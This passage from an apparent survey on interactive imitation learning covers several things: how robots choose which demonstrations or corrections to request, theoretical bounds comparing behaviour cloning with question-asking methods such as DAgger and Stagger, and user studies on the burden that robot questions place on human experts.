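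The new method's lead over the other methods shrank as the agent was allowed more demonstrations. On three of the settings, the lead averaged 9.1 points with 10 demonstrations, 2.9 with 20 and 2.8 with 40. The new method improved with more demonstrations, but the other methods improved more.

To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time on the same three settings.

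| Part removed or replaced | Average change in success, in points |
|---|---|
| Grouping (the agent asks about the failure with the highest loss instead) | −4.4 |
| The written request (the agent uses the nearest unused failure instead) | −3.3 |
| The list of constraints | −2.4 |
| New arrangements built from several failures | −1.3 |
| Memory of earlier corrections | −0.7 |

Removing the groups hurt the method most, leaving it behind its best rival on average. In these tasks, the agent benefited mainly from spreading its requests over different kinds of failure, and much less from being able to ask about arrangements it had never encountered. These estimates are rough because the researchers ran each variant on only three settings.

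The experiments leave several practical questions open. They used no physical robot. A person gave the demonstrations only in the grid task. In the other tasks they came from a trained policy or a script, which doesn't tire or vary in skill as a human teacher does. The six numbers describing each failure came directly from the simulator, whereas a real robot would have to estimate them from its cameras. A demonstration that begins before the trouble starts may also take longer to give, and the comparison didn't measure this because it counted only the number of demonstrations.

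The system can't determine whether the policy failed because a demonstration was missing or because the policy didn't learn from one it was trained on, so the system may keep asking for similar demonstrations.

### Asking for the missing link

Sometimes the agent already knows most of what a task requires and lacks only a connection. *Missing Bridges* (Jacobson, Qureshi and Xue, 2026) studies a simulated robot that fetches coloured canisters from a cabinet. The 72 tasks combine 6 layouts with 12 work orders, each for three canisters in a fixed sequence. In each layout, two canisters block part of the cabinet.

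The robot began with 24 demonstrations. They included every layout and every order, but only in combinations where the blocking canisters were already out of the way. It could do 42 of the 72 tasks by recombining parts of these demonstrations.

Their method, AALT (Adaptive Agents via Latent Topologies), builds a map from the demonstrations. The points on the map, called hubs, are states where demonstrations begin, end, meet or part. The links are stretches of behaviour that lead from one hub to another, each with an estimated reliability, r, between 0 and 1. The reliability of a route is the product of the reliabilities of its links. If R(x) is the reliability of the best route for task x, or 0 if there is none, then the value of the whole map is the average over the tasks:

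C = E[R(x)]

To choose a request, the agent adds each missing link to the map in turn and calculates how much C would rise. It then shows the expert two recorded states and asks how to get from the first to the second. Jacobson and colleagues call such a demonstration a bridge.

Suppose a missing link would open a route for 12 of the 72 tasks. The route would combine a known behaviour with reliability 0.9, the new link at 0.8 and another known behaviour at 0.9. Its reliability would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648, so C would rise by 12/72 × 0.648 ≈ 0.11. A link that completed a route for a single task could add at most 1/72, or about 0.014. The agent would ask for a demonstration of the first link, even if it consisted only of moving one canister aside.

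In the experiment, the agent asked for three demonstrations, which contained only five moves in total. The number of tasks the robot could do rose from 42 to 54, then 64, then 72. The agent then stopped asking because no remaining link was worth more than the limit the designers had set.

The main comparison was with Active Multi-task Fine-tuning (AMF), a 2025 method by Bagatella and colleagues. AMF requests the demonstration expected to most reduce uncertainty about the expert's actions, averaged over all the tasks. The original version requests demonstrations of complete tasks. Two other comparisons were with a version of AMF that chose from the same bridges as AALT, and with an agent that chose among those bridges at random.

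| How the agent chose | Demonstrations | Moves demonstrated | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AALT | 3 | 5 | 100% |
| Random bridges | 20 | 98 | 88.6% |
| AMF, choosing bridges | 20 | 119 | 82.5% |
| AMF, choosing complete tasks | 20 | 172 | 46.9% |

The strongest competing method was therefore choosing bridges at random. Much of the improvement came from being able to ask for bridges at all, since even random ones raised the share of tasks the robot completed from 58% to 88.6%. Choosing bridges well let the robot do better with far fewer of them.

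AMF chose poorly because it selected demonstrations for what they would reveal about the expert. Two-thirds of the bridges it chose led straight to a finished order. They averaged nearly eight moves, and the robot could do slightly fewer tasks after them. Almost half of the requests from the version that asked for complete tasks were for tasks it had already seen. That version also forgot some tasks each time it learned new ones, so it could do hardly more at the end than at the start.

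Jacobson and colleagues show how their measure is related to information. Let p be the probability that the expert can supply a given bridge, and H(p) the uncertainty about whether that will happen. If every learned behaviour always works, then the information that the request would give about which tasks the robot will be able to do is

information = H(p) × rise in C

If the expert can certainly supply a bridge, H(p) is zero and asking for it gives no information of this kind, even if the bridge opens thirty tasks. The agent therefore ignores H(p) and asks for the bridge that would raise C the most.

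The canister world suits the method very well. The researchers created the gaps by leaving out certain combinations, and short moves were enough to fill them. The simulator also carried out every valid move perfectly, which a real arm would not, and told the agent which moves were invalid. If a robot fails because it can't grip a canister, no new link will help. The agent also judges one link at a time, so it may ignore two links that open a route only together. It can ask only about hubs that appear in its first demonstrations, whereas DISEIL can construct new starting states.

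### What each approach needs

| | Calling when confidence is low | A person takes over | DISEIL | AALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the demonstration starts | Where the robot is | Where the robot is | Where a run went wrong, or in a new arrangement | In a recorded state |
| Does someone have to set up that state? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it need a list of constraints? | No | No | Yes | No, but the expert may find the request impossible |
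| What confidence estimates are for | Deciding whether to ask | Nothing | Finding where a failed run went wrong | Rating the routes on the map |
| Tested on physical robots? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Setting up a state is easy in a simulator. In a real kitchen, someone can turn a plate sideways on the counter but can't put it back in mid-air, halfway out of the gripper. For accidents that happen quickly, a requested demonstration has to start either shortly before the accident or after it. An agent that waits for trouble avoids this problem because it is already in the state when the expert takes over. However, the trouble has to actually happen, and the expert has to take over in time.

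A list of constraints also takes work to write, and it has to cover the expert's limits as well as the robot's. In DISEIL's block-pushing task, the expert was a program that could turn the block in only one direction, so the researchers had to exclude every arrangement that required turning it the other way. A person's limits are harder to write down. AALT needs no list because it drops a request after the expert fails at it, but each impossible request takes up some of the expert's time.

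Both approaches need accurate estimates of confidence, but a wrong estimate does more damage to an agent that waits. If that agent is wrongly confident, it doesn't ask for help, and nobody learns of the mistake until it causes a failure. DISEIL instead starts from runs that are known to have failed. If the policy's loss never stayed high during a run, the system picks the moment when the loss was highest. It may then misjudge where the mistake began, but it can't overlook the failure. This approach requires a reliable test of success and a setting where the agent can fail repeatedly without harm.

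The evidence so far favours takeovers for a physical robot that someone is already supervising. The case for specifying the demonstration is strongest when the robot can practise in a good simulator and the expert has time for only about ten requests.

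## Can it be proved that asking needs less help from the expert?

In the robot experiments above, corrections usually improved a policy more than extra recordings did. Several groups have tried to prove that an agent that asks needs less help, but their theorems seem to contradict one another, mainly because the groups measure help in different units. Some count the runs in which the expert takes part, however many actions the expert supplies in each, while others count the actions.

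### The worst case

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* studies tasks with |S| states and T steps, where each step carries a reward between 0 and 1. The right action may differ in every state and at every step, so the learner can't generalise from one to another. After N recorded runs of an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the expected regret of behaviour cloning is at most of the order of

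|S|T² / N

The recordings nearly always include the common states, and the expert seldom visits the rare ones. At any given step, the chance that the expert is in a state missing from the recordings is therefore at most about |S|/N. Substituting this for ε in the older T²ε bound gives the result.

The paper then covers a learner that acts in N runs of its own and may ask for the expert's action in every state it visits. In the worst case, its regret is still of the order of |S|T²/N, whatever algorithm it uses, so DAgger can't beat behaviour cloning on every task.

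In one example, a robot is on a ledge with many footholds, each with one safe next move. A safe move takes the robot to another foothold at random, and a wrong one makes it fall and lose all further reward. Some footholds come up so rarely that the robot is likely to miss them in N runs. Being allowed to ask doesn't help with those, because the robot never reached them while the expert was available, so it has to guess if it lands on one later.

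The proof covers only questions about states the agent visits. If the robot could describe any foothold to the expert beforehand, and each foothold's safe move never changed, it would need at most one answer per foothold. That is practical for a ledge with 50 footholds, but a robot that sees through cameras has far too many possible states to ask about them all.

It also helps the learner to know the transition function exactly. The same paper gives a method in which such a learner copies the expert in the recorded states and elsewhere picks actions that keep its state distribution close to the recorded one. The learner's regret is at most of the order of |S|T^1.5/N, a better guarantee than any learner without that knowledge can achieve by asking about the states it visits.

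### Counting runs

In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra published a better guarantee for behaviour cloning in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. Suppose that the agent has a list of B candidate policies, that the expert's own policy is on it, and that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let G be the most reward that a whole run can bring. After N recordings, the regret is at most of the order of

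G log B / N

The limit doesn't depend directly on the number of steps, T. If the only reward is 1 for finishing the chore, the limit is the same for 100 steps as for 4,000, provided that the list of candidates doesn't get longer. If every step can bring a reward of 1, then G = T, and the limit grows in proportion to T instead of T².

The argument is short when the candidates also act the same way every time:

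1. Let p be the probability that a candidate would depart from the expert somewhere in a run. Each recording then exposes it with probability p.
2. The candidate survives N recordings with probability (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN).
3. With B candidates, it is unlikely that any with p well above log B / N survives.
4. A surviving candidate therefore departs from the expert in at most about log B / N of its runs, and loses at most G in each of those.

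The older analysis started from ε, the error rate per step. If each step adds a separate risk, the chance of departing from the expert somewhere in a run of T steps can be as high as Tε. The newer analysis bounds that chance directly. A longer recording also gives more opportunities to detect a bad candidate.

The new bound is consistent with the worst case. If the right action can differ in every state and at every step, there are |A|^(|S|T) possible policies, where |A| is the number of actions. Then log B = |S|T log |A|, and with G = T the bound is again proportional to T². A policy that follows the same rule at every step avoids the extra factor of T. The bound is also weaker for an expert whose actions vary. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives it as T√(log B / N), so halving the regret takes four times as many recordings.

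Foster, Block and Misra also proved that no interactive method can improve on behaviour cloning in general when the expert's help is counted per run. Li and Zhang (2025) point out in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* that the proof uses a task in which the agent stays in its starting state for the whole run. In that task, a recording and a run full of questions both reveal only the expert's action in that one state.

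Asking can still reduce the number of runs in some cases. In *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) returned to tasks where the learner can't generalise between states, but assumed that the expert can recover from mistakes with little loss. Under that assumption, interactive learners have an advantage even when the expert's help is counted per run.

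### Counting answers

In the task where the agent never leaves its starting state, a recording contains the same action T times. An agent that asks one question per run needs only 1/T as many expert actions to learn the same amount. Li and Zhang prove that asking requires fewer expert actions in a much wider range of tasks, as long as mistakes are easy to recover from.

They measure this by the recovery cost, u, which is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert then takes over, as in DAgger's guarantee:

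u = max over s and a of [V^E(s) − Q^E(s, a)]

Here V^E(s) is the reward the expert would collect from state *s*, and Q^E(s, a) is what the expert would collect if the agent first took action *a*.

Their method, Stagger, is a version of DAgger that asks one question per round:

1. Give every candidate policy the same weight.
2. Do a run, picking a candidate at random by weight at each step and taking its action.
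3. Choose one state from the run at random and ask what the expert would do there.
4. Eliminate the candidates that would have acted differently, then return to step 2.
5. After n rounds, pick one round at random and use the policy from that round.

If the expert's policy is on the list, then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most

uT (log B + 2 log(1/δ)) / n

In each round, the share of the remaining weight that the agent eliminates equals the probability that it would have acted wrongly in the state it asked about. The expert's policy is never eliminated, so at least 1/B of the original weight always remains, and the shares eliminated over all rounds add up to at most log B. With a million candidates, the agent can expect to be wrong on at most 14 of its questions, however many it asks.

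The agent picks each state it asks about at random from a run, so its error rate on the questions is also its error rate over the whole run. Averaged over n rounds, that rate is at most log B / n. A run of T steps then contains at most T log B / n mistakes, each causing a loss of at most u. The δ term allows for bad luck.

How much is lost in recovering from a mistake also matters when no candidate matches the expert exactly. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives an example where nobody can recover from a mistake, and every method, interactive or not, can lose as much as T²ε.

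Li and Zhang compared Stagger with behaviour cloning on four simulated robots that walk, run or hop for 1,000 steps, with trained programs as experts. With the same number of expert actions, Stagger did better and varied less between attempts, and on several robots it matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many. The gains were largest on the harder tasks. The theorem assumes a finite set of actions, but the robots' actions were continuous, such as the force applied at each joint, so the experiments support the idea more than they test the formula.

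*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) separated the number of expert actions from the states those actions were for. In this study, a robot learned from a program how to retrieve objects from a pile.

| States in the training data | Expert actions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Reached by the expert | 26,373 | 66.7% |
| Reached by the expert | 111,555 | 78.8% |
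| Reached by the learner | 26,373 | 87.8% |
| Both, collected with DAgger | 111,555 | 90.7% |

The learner did better with expert actions for states it had reached than with four times as many actions from the expert's own runs. The comparison slightly understates the expert help needed for the third row, because a learner needs some training before it is useful to ask about its runs.

### Two verdicts on one task

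Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, each worth up to 1, so G = 1,000. The agent has a million candidate policies, a wrong action loses at most 10 if the expert then takes over, and the designer will accept a regret of 10. If we ignore constants and the allowance for bad luck, the two guarantees require the following.

| | Recordings | One question per run |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the expert takes part | 1,400 | 13,800 |
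| Actions that the expert supplies | 1.4 million | 13,800 |

Letting the agent ask takes a hundredth as many actions as using recordings, but ten times as many runs. Asking is therefore better for someone who pays per action, while recordings are better for someone who pays per run.

Neither measure of the expert's effort is quite right for a person. Answering a question usually takes longer than recording one step, since the expert has to look at an unfamiliar state first. Li and Zhang use C for the ratio of the effort of answering a question to the effort of recording a step, and show that asking has the better guarantee if C is well below G/u, which is 100 here. In the simulated kitchen described at the beginning, the computer recorded 30 actions a second, so 100 actions take just over three seconds, and the expert would have to answer each question faster than that. If the robot acted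 once a second, the expert would have 100 seconds.

If one mistake could ruin the whole run, u would be 1,000 and G/u would be 1. The agent would then need as many answers as there are actions in the recordings, so asking would have no advantage even if each answer took no longer than a recorded step.

These figures compare the methods' guarantees, and a particular task may need far less help from the expert with either one. Li and Zhang also leave open how few answers the best possible method would need in general.

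### Recordings first, questions afterwards

An untrained agent may ask many useless questions, because its early runs go wrong almost at once. Li and Zhang therefore also analyse a mixture, Warm-Stagger, which first eliminates every candidate that disagrees with a set of recordings and then asks questions to choose among the rest. Its guarantee is never much worse than the guarantee for questions alone. It may be worse than the guarantee for recordings alone by a factor of up to T, though Li and Zhang suspect that this factor comes from their proof and not from the method.

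On some tasks the mixture needs far less help than either source by itself. Their example is a car on the edge of a cliff:

- On the edge, a wrong action sends the car over, and the run is lost.
- Even with the expert driving, the car occasionally slides onto a safe slope beside the edge. The right action there returns it to the edge.
- A wrong action on the slope takes the car to a rest area, where it stays until it finds the one action that leads out.

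The expert never makes a mistake on the slope, so it never enters the rest area. An agent trained only on recordings therefore never learns how to leave the rest area, and has to avoid it by learning the right action almost everywhere on the slope. An agent that only asks keeps driving off the cliff before it has seen much of the edge. An agent that can ask and also has recordings that cover the edge can drive safely until it slips into the rest area, where one answer from the expert is enough to teach it how to leave.

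Li and Zhang prove that on a task with S states, the mixture can match the expert after roughly S/T recordings and a few questions. On the same task, behaviour cloning can still do badly after a number of recordings proportional to S, and Stagger can still do badly after a number of questions proportional to S × T.

They also simulated a version with 200 places on the edge, 1,000 on the slope and runs of 100 steps. Behaviour cloning did poorly even when its recordings covered 80% of the slope. The mixture learned much faster than either alternative when it started with 800 recorded actions, but with only 200, it first had to learn about the edge by asking.

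On the simulated walking robots, the mixture did about as well as questions alone when an answer used as much of the budget as a recorded action. When an answer used twice as much, the mixture did best overall if recordings made up a suitable share of the budget. Li and Zhang tried an eighth, a quarter and a half, and the theory doesn't determine the right share in advance.

### Experts who slip and learners that can't copy them

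The guarantee for behaviour cloning assumes an expert worth copying at every step. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert who slips at each step with probability η, and ask how an agent can do as well as the expert would without slips. They prove that if the expert slips about once or more per run, the number of recordings an agent needs to learn from recordings alone can grow exponentially with the length of the task, T. If the agent can ask about the states it reaches, the number of rounds it needs grows at most with T².

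If an expert makes a mistake on a tenth of the steps, only about one in 38,000 runs of 100 steps is free of mistakes. Ordinary recordings therefore hardly ever include the later states of a mistake-free run. An agent that asks can work out the intended action from many answers, take it, and then ask about the states that follow.

These theorems assume that the agent knows how often and in what way the expert slips. Sriraman and colleagues extend them to cases where the agent doesn't know this, provided that the expert always intends the same action in the same state and doesn't slip too often. They also trained language models to add 31 numbers in modular arithmetic and to solve maths problems, with another program as the expert. Asking by their method clearly beat copying the program's output when the program was unreliable, and did about equally well when it was reliable.

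Sometimes the expert is reliable but the agent's program is too small to reproduce what the expert does. An expert who chooses arbitrarily between two equally good doors may follow a pattern too complicated for the agent to learn, even though the value of each door is simple to represent. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that an agent able to represent those values can match the expert's reward if it can ask about the states it reaches. An agent that learns only from recordings needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy, because it may choose a different door from the expert, and the recordings don't show what the expert would do behind it.

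Their method did better than behaviour cloning and DAgger in simulated control tasks, and its advantage was greatest when the learner's neural network was much smaller than the expert's. The guarantee is weak because the number of questions can grow with the fifth power of the task's length. It shows that asking makes the problem solvable, but not that the learner needs little help from the expert.

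Another proof concerns several agents that learn from experts playing a game. Each agent must play well against opponents who change their tactics, even if the recorded experts never changed theirs. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) shows that behaviour cloning uses such recordings about as well as possible, yet fails to learn in some simple grid worlds. The paper's interactive method needs about four times as much data to halve the error, compared with 256 times as much under the best earlier guarantee for an interactive method.

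### Can the agent know when to stop asking?

All these guarantees are for an agent that learns over many runs and can start again after a disaster. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies an agent that acts in one endless run and can't start again. This agent never stops asking questions altogether, but it asks them less and less often.

The agent gives each candidate policy a probability and updates it whenever the expert acts. At each step it does the following:

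1. Keep the most probable candidates. One stays in if its probability is at least α times the total for itself and all the candidates ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses.
2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of these candidates gives it.
3. Take each action with that lowest probability.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, let the expert choose the action.

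Suppose one candidate gives "left" a probability of 0.7 and "right" 0.3, while another gives each 0.5. The agent goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.2. When the candidates agree completely, it doesn't ask.

Let w be the probability that the agent gave the expert's true policy at the start, and θ the probability of asking at a given step. Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average,

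sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| (24/w + 12) / α³

Because the sum is finite, θ must shrink towards zero. The true policy also provably stays among the top candidates forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the agent is never more likely to take an action by itself than the expert would be to take it. For example, if the expert would never drive onto a wet floor, the agent will never do so by itself.

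Small differences could still add up over a long run. Cohen and colleagues show that a standard measure of the difference between what happens under the agent and the expert grows at most in proportion to t^(2/3) after t steps, so the average difference per step approaches zero. They also prove a limit on the probability of any event that would have been very unlikely with the expert in control.

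These limits are useless as forecasts. With three actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the true policy stays among the top candidates with 99% probability, but the theorem allows about 760 trillion steps on which the agent asks with a probability of 10% or more. At 30 steps a second, that is about 800,000 years. With the same values, the theorem about unlikely events gives no useful limit even over 1,000 steps, unless the event would have been astronomically unlikely under the expert.

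Results were much better in a small simulation, where the agent took over from a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The agent had about half a million candidate policies, and it asked the travel agent for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps. Clients wanted nothing on most of the 32,768 steps, but the agent still handled roughly 96% of their requests alone. No client left in any of the 20 repetitions.

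Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove a related result for an agent that can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. Some of its mistakes may be irreversible, and there may be infinitely many states. Its average regret and average number of questions per step both fall towards zero over time. But this agent, too, may need its mentor again at any point.

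### If the expert's policy is not on the list

Cohen and colleagues assume that the expert's true policy is on the agent's list of candidates, a condition known as realizability. In theory, the list could include every computer program that runs fast enough, with longer programs starting at lower probabilities. The expert's policy might then start with a tiny probability, w. If the designer halves α along with w, the limit on asking becomes about 16 times higher. Cohen and colleagues accept that when the expert is a real person, it is often infeasible to make a list that contains the true policy.

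Without realizability, the agent can stop asking too early. Suppose a delivery robot's candidate policies all ignore whether a floor is wet. They agree at every wet floor, so the robot has zero probability of asking there and drives across, even though its expert would always turn back. Stagger would keep asking, but its proof also fails because it assumes that one policy is consistent with every answer. The guarantees for RAIL and PAC-EIG depend on similar assumptions.

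Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that an agent would still be fairly safe if its closest candidate rarely caused harm, but they don't prove it. A designer could also have the agent occasionally ask at random, even when its candidates agree. If the expert gave an answer that every candidate had ruled out, the designer would know that the list of candidates was incomplete.

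## What does asking cost the person, and who picks better examples?

The expert is a program in the proofs above and in most of the experiments. It answers immediately, never tires, and gives the same answer about a state whether it is given a picture of that state or has just driven into it. Some studies have measured how people perform as the expert, though most had no more than 24 participants.

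### Steering a robot and labelling its mistakes

In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster of four. Each student first steered the arm through 20 demonstrations with a game controller. One version of the robot then learned from 40 more demonstrations. The other version used DAgger, in which the robot tried the task 40 times by itself and the student watched each attempt on video at half speed and marked with a mouse how the arm should have moved.

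The robots that learned only from demonstrations succeeded in about 60% of the tests, and those trained with DAgger in about 40%. In the kart-racing game, DAgger with a person's labels had done clearly better than copying. But that person had to supply only the steering, while the students had to judge how far the arm should extend and turn.

Laskey and colleagues looked at two possible causes. One was that the robot's mistakes put it in positions where it had to back away or change direction sharply, which is harder to learn than a simple push. In their example, a car turns onto a muddy track instead of a paved road. Most of the expert's labels then show how to drive on the track, and a simple learner may get better at that without learning to avoid the wrong turn.

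The other possible cause was that the labels did not match what the students would really have done. To test this, the researchers asked five of the students to steer the arm through five demonstrations each and then label their own recordings, trying to reproduce the movements they had just made. The correlation between the labels and the original movements was 0.60 for turning the arm and 0.22 for extending it, where a perfect match would have given 1.

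A person who is steering sees at once when a push is too weak and corrects it, but when labelling a video they have to predict the effect of each push and never find out whether they were right.

This is the most direct evidence on whether people's answers about a pictured state match what they do in it, since it compares the same people in the same states. It comes from only five people, and some of the mismatch may be due to the switch from a controller to a mouse. It also concerns exact distances and angles, and people may do much better when they only have to choose between moving left, moving right and doing nothing, as in the motorway task of 2011.

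Experiments with a program as the expert would not have revealed the problem. On 100 random grids, Laskey and colleagues found that DAgger did better than demonstrations when the learner was too simple to copy the expert exactly, and equally well when the learner was flexible enough. With the flexible learner, the two methods did equally well even when the expert's action was random 30% of the time, so occasional random errors don't explain the students' results.

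A person who takes over from the robot does see the effects of each action, which may be one reason corrections worked so well for Ai and colleagues. But takeovers are often clumsy. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people with teleoperation experience supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, and compared about 40,000 steps of human control with the choices of a well-trained program. On average, a corrective action left the robot 3.16 times as many steps from its goal as the best action would have, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30% of the takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the person stepped in.

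These figures rely on the program's estimates of the distance to the goal, which may undervalue approaches it never learned. Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that a robot should treat corrections as hints about what to try rather than actions to copy. They also found that people usually stepped in after progress had stalled for a while, so the original mistake may come well before the first corrected state.

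### Which questions are easy to answer?

Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) tested three kinds of question in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*. In a label query, the robot performs a motion and asks whether it was right. The robot can also move its arm to a starting position and request a demonstration from there. In a feature query, it asks about the task in general, such as whether the angle of a bottle matters.

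Eighteen people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, add salt and pour a drink, and then answered two questions about each skill.

| Kind of question | Time to ask | Time to answer | People who found it smartest | People who found it easiest to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label query (was this motion right?) | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 3 | 10 |
| Demonstration request | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 2 | 3 |
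| Feature query (does this matter?) | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 13 | 5 |

People answered label queries fastest, but they first had to watch the robot perform the whole motion. Counting that time, label and feature queries each took about 17 seconds, and a demonstration request took 31. The differences in how easy people found the questions could be due to chance. The researchers wrote the questions in advance. They used only one kind for each skill, so some of the differences may come from the skills rather than the kind of question.

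A quick answer can leave out an important condition. One participant told Simon that a way of pouring cereal was right, but wrote afterwards that it would work only with a full box. An agent that relied on the "yes" alone would spill the cereal or misjudge the amount when the box was half empty.

Cakmak and Thomaz also studied what people ask when they are the learners. Twelve people watched videos of unfamiliar tasks and then asked the experimenter about 40 questions each. Of these questions, 82% were about features and only 4% were requests for the experimenter to suggest or show an action. So people tend not to make the action queries and demonstration requests that most of the methods described so far depend on. Feature queries could also settle things that are hard to infer from actions. For example, a delivery robot could ask whether its operator minds wet concrete as much as wet marble.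 The designer would have to give the robot a way to put its features into words, which is easier for floors than for the numbers inside a neural network.

### When to interrupt

How much a question burdens someone can depend on when it is asked. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which a computer interrupted people either in the middle of a task or at a natural break. Those interrupted in the middle took longer, made more errors and felt more annoyed and anxious.

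However, a robot that never asks for help can be more tiring to supervise than one that does. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people supervise a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while they also checked photographs of objects it had found. Each person did three ten-minute sessions. In one, the robot never asked for help. In another, it asked whenever it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had covered no new ground for 10. In the third, it used a rule learned from earlier runs, which took into account whether the robot was likely to get moving again by itself and whether a person's help was likely to make a difference.

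With the learned rule, the robot asked for help 10.7 times per session on average, and 63% of its requests led to useful help. With the fixed rule, it asked 17.0 times, and 47% did. The robot also explored the largest area with the learned rule. On a standard questionnaire, people rated their workload at 39 with the learned rule, 44 with the fixed rule and 52 without requests. Several said that when the robot could call them, they didn't have to keep watching it. This robot asked for help to get unstuck and did not learn from it, so the study measures the burden of requests but not what an agent could learn from them.

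*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that a robot asks in order to learn. Eighteen people wearing smart glasses put away household objects and taught a robot who owned each object, what it was for and where it belonged. Each person tried three ways of teaching and rated the burden of each on scales from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest).

| | The person decides what to teach | The robot asks afterwards | The robot asks during the task |
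|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Keeping track of what the robot still lacks | 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Having to recall what happened | 3.9 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Interruption | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| People who liked it best | 2 | 5 | 11 |

Asking questions hardly changed the total burden on people, but it did change what caused it. When the robot asked, people worried less about what to teach. If it saved its questions for the end, they had to remember what they had done with each object. Questions during the task seemed more disruptive, though the evidence for this was weak. Some people who noticed the interruptions still preferred them to having to remember. Hu and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate.

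These results complicate the rule that an agent should ask when the expected gain exceeds a fixed penalty, because the penalty may depend on when the agent asks. For a question about a cup, it might be low while the person is holding the cup and higher a minute later, when they are busy with something else. It might change again at the end of the task, when they are free but may have forgotten.

### One demonstration or several answers?

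An agent that requests a demonstration takes up more of a person's time than one that asks about a single state, but it also learns more. Bajgar and colleagues compared the two in 2024 on small grids, with a program as the expert. In both cases, the agent picked the state from which it expected to learn the most.

The agent unsurprisingly learned more from one demonstration than from one answer, since a demonstration starts with the expert's action in the state that the agent picked. But the demonstrations contained 8.8 actions on average, and the agent learned less from one demonstration than from 8.8 answers about separately chosen states. When the agent requests a demonstration, it picks only the first state, and it may already be able to predict many of the later actions.

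A demonstration was therefore worth between 1 and 8.8 separate answers. If a demonstration takes D seconds and is worth k answers, separate answers take less of the person's time when each one takes less than D/k seconds. The people who taught Simon took 24.1 seconds per demonstration, which would give the following limits on the time per answer.

| Answers that teach as much as one demonstration (k) | Separate answers are better if each takes less than |
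|---|---|
| 1 | 24.1 s |
| 2 | 12.0 s |
| 4 | 6.0 s |
| 8.8 | 2.7 s |

With these figures, the agent should ask about single states if people can answer in under 2.7 seconds, and request demonstrations if an answer takes longer than 24.1 seconds. Between those times, the choice depends on k, which Bajgar and colleagues did not measure directly. On the grid with the jail, k seems to have been close to 1, because the agent could learn almost everything it needed from single actions in a few states. It was higher on a grid where every square had its own random reward.

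The lower limit, D/8.8, is the time that one action takes during a demonstration. Separate answers are sure to be better only if a person can take in a new scene and answer as quickly as they would act in the middle of the task. People can't do this for a robot that records 30 actions a second. But successive actions on such a robot are nearly identical, so a demonstration is probably worth far fewer answers than it has actions.

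No study has timed people on action queries in a way that would show whether asking about single states is better. If action queries took as long as Simon's label queries (3.3 seconds), asking about single states would be better when k was below 7.3. If they took as long as the feature queries (7.2 seconds), k would have to be below 3.4.

The calculation also assumes that people are equally reliable in both cases, but the students' labels suggest that they may not be. Suppose each question is a choice between two equally likely actions, and people are right 90% of the time about a picture but always right when they are in control. Each answer then carries 0.53 bits of information instead of 1, so the agent needs nearly twice as many answers, and the limit at k = 4 falls from 6.0 seconds to 3.2. Time spent setting up a demonstration raises the limit. If somebody needs 30 seconds to arrange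 the objects first, D is 54.1 seconds and the limit at k = 4 rises to 13.5.

### An expert who sets out to teach

The expert can also choose demonstrations to teach, rather than just to do the task well. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes learning as a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. Most methods of reward inference assume that the person collects as much reward as possible during the demonstration. The paper shows that this isn't always the person's best strategy, because a demonstration that earns less may teach the robot to earn more later.

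In their example, a robot has to learn which parts of a map are valuable. An expert who is just doing the task heads for the best area, so the robot learns where that is but little about the rest of the map. In an instructive demonstration, the expert also visits another good area, which gives the robot a more accurate estimate of the reward function.

In the small grid with a hazard on one side of the path, going round the safe side instead of straight across leaves the expert about 1.5 worse off (8.1 − 6.6). But the robot can learn from the detour which side is safe, which is worth about 4 if a chair later blocks the path. With a single later trip, the detour is therefore worthwhile if the chance of having to get round a chair is more than about 38%. With many later trips, a much smaller chance on each would be enough.

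The robot also has to interpret the detour correctly. If it assumes every demonstration is the best possible performance, neither hazard explains why the expert left the straight path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say designers should expect people who want to communicate something to depart from expert behaviour.

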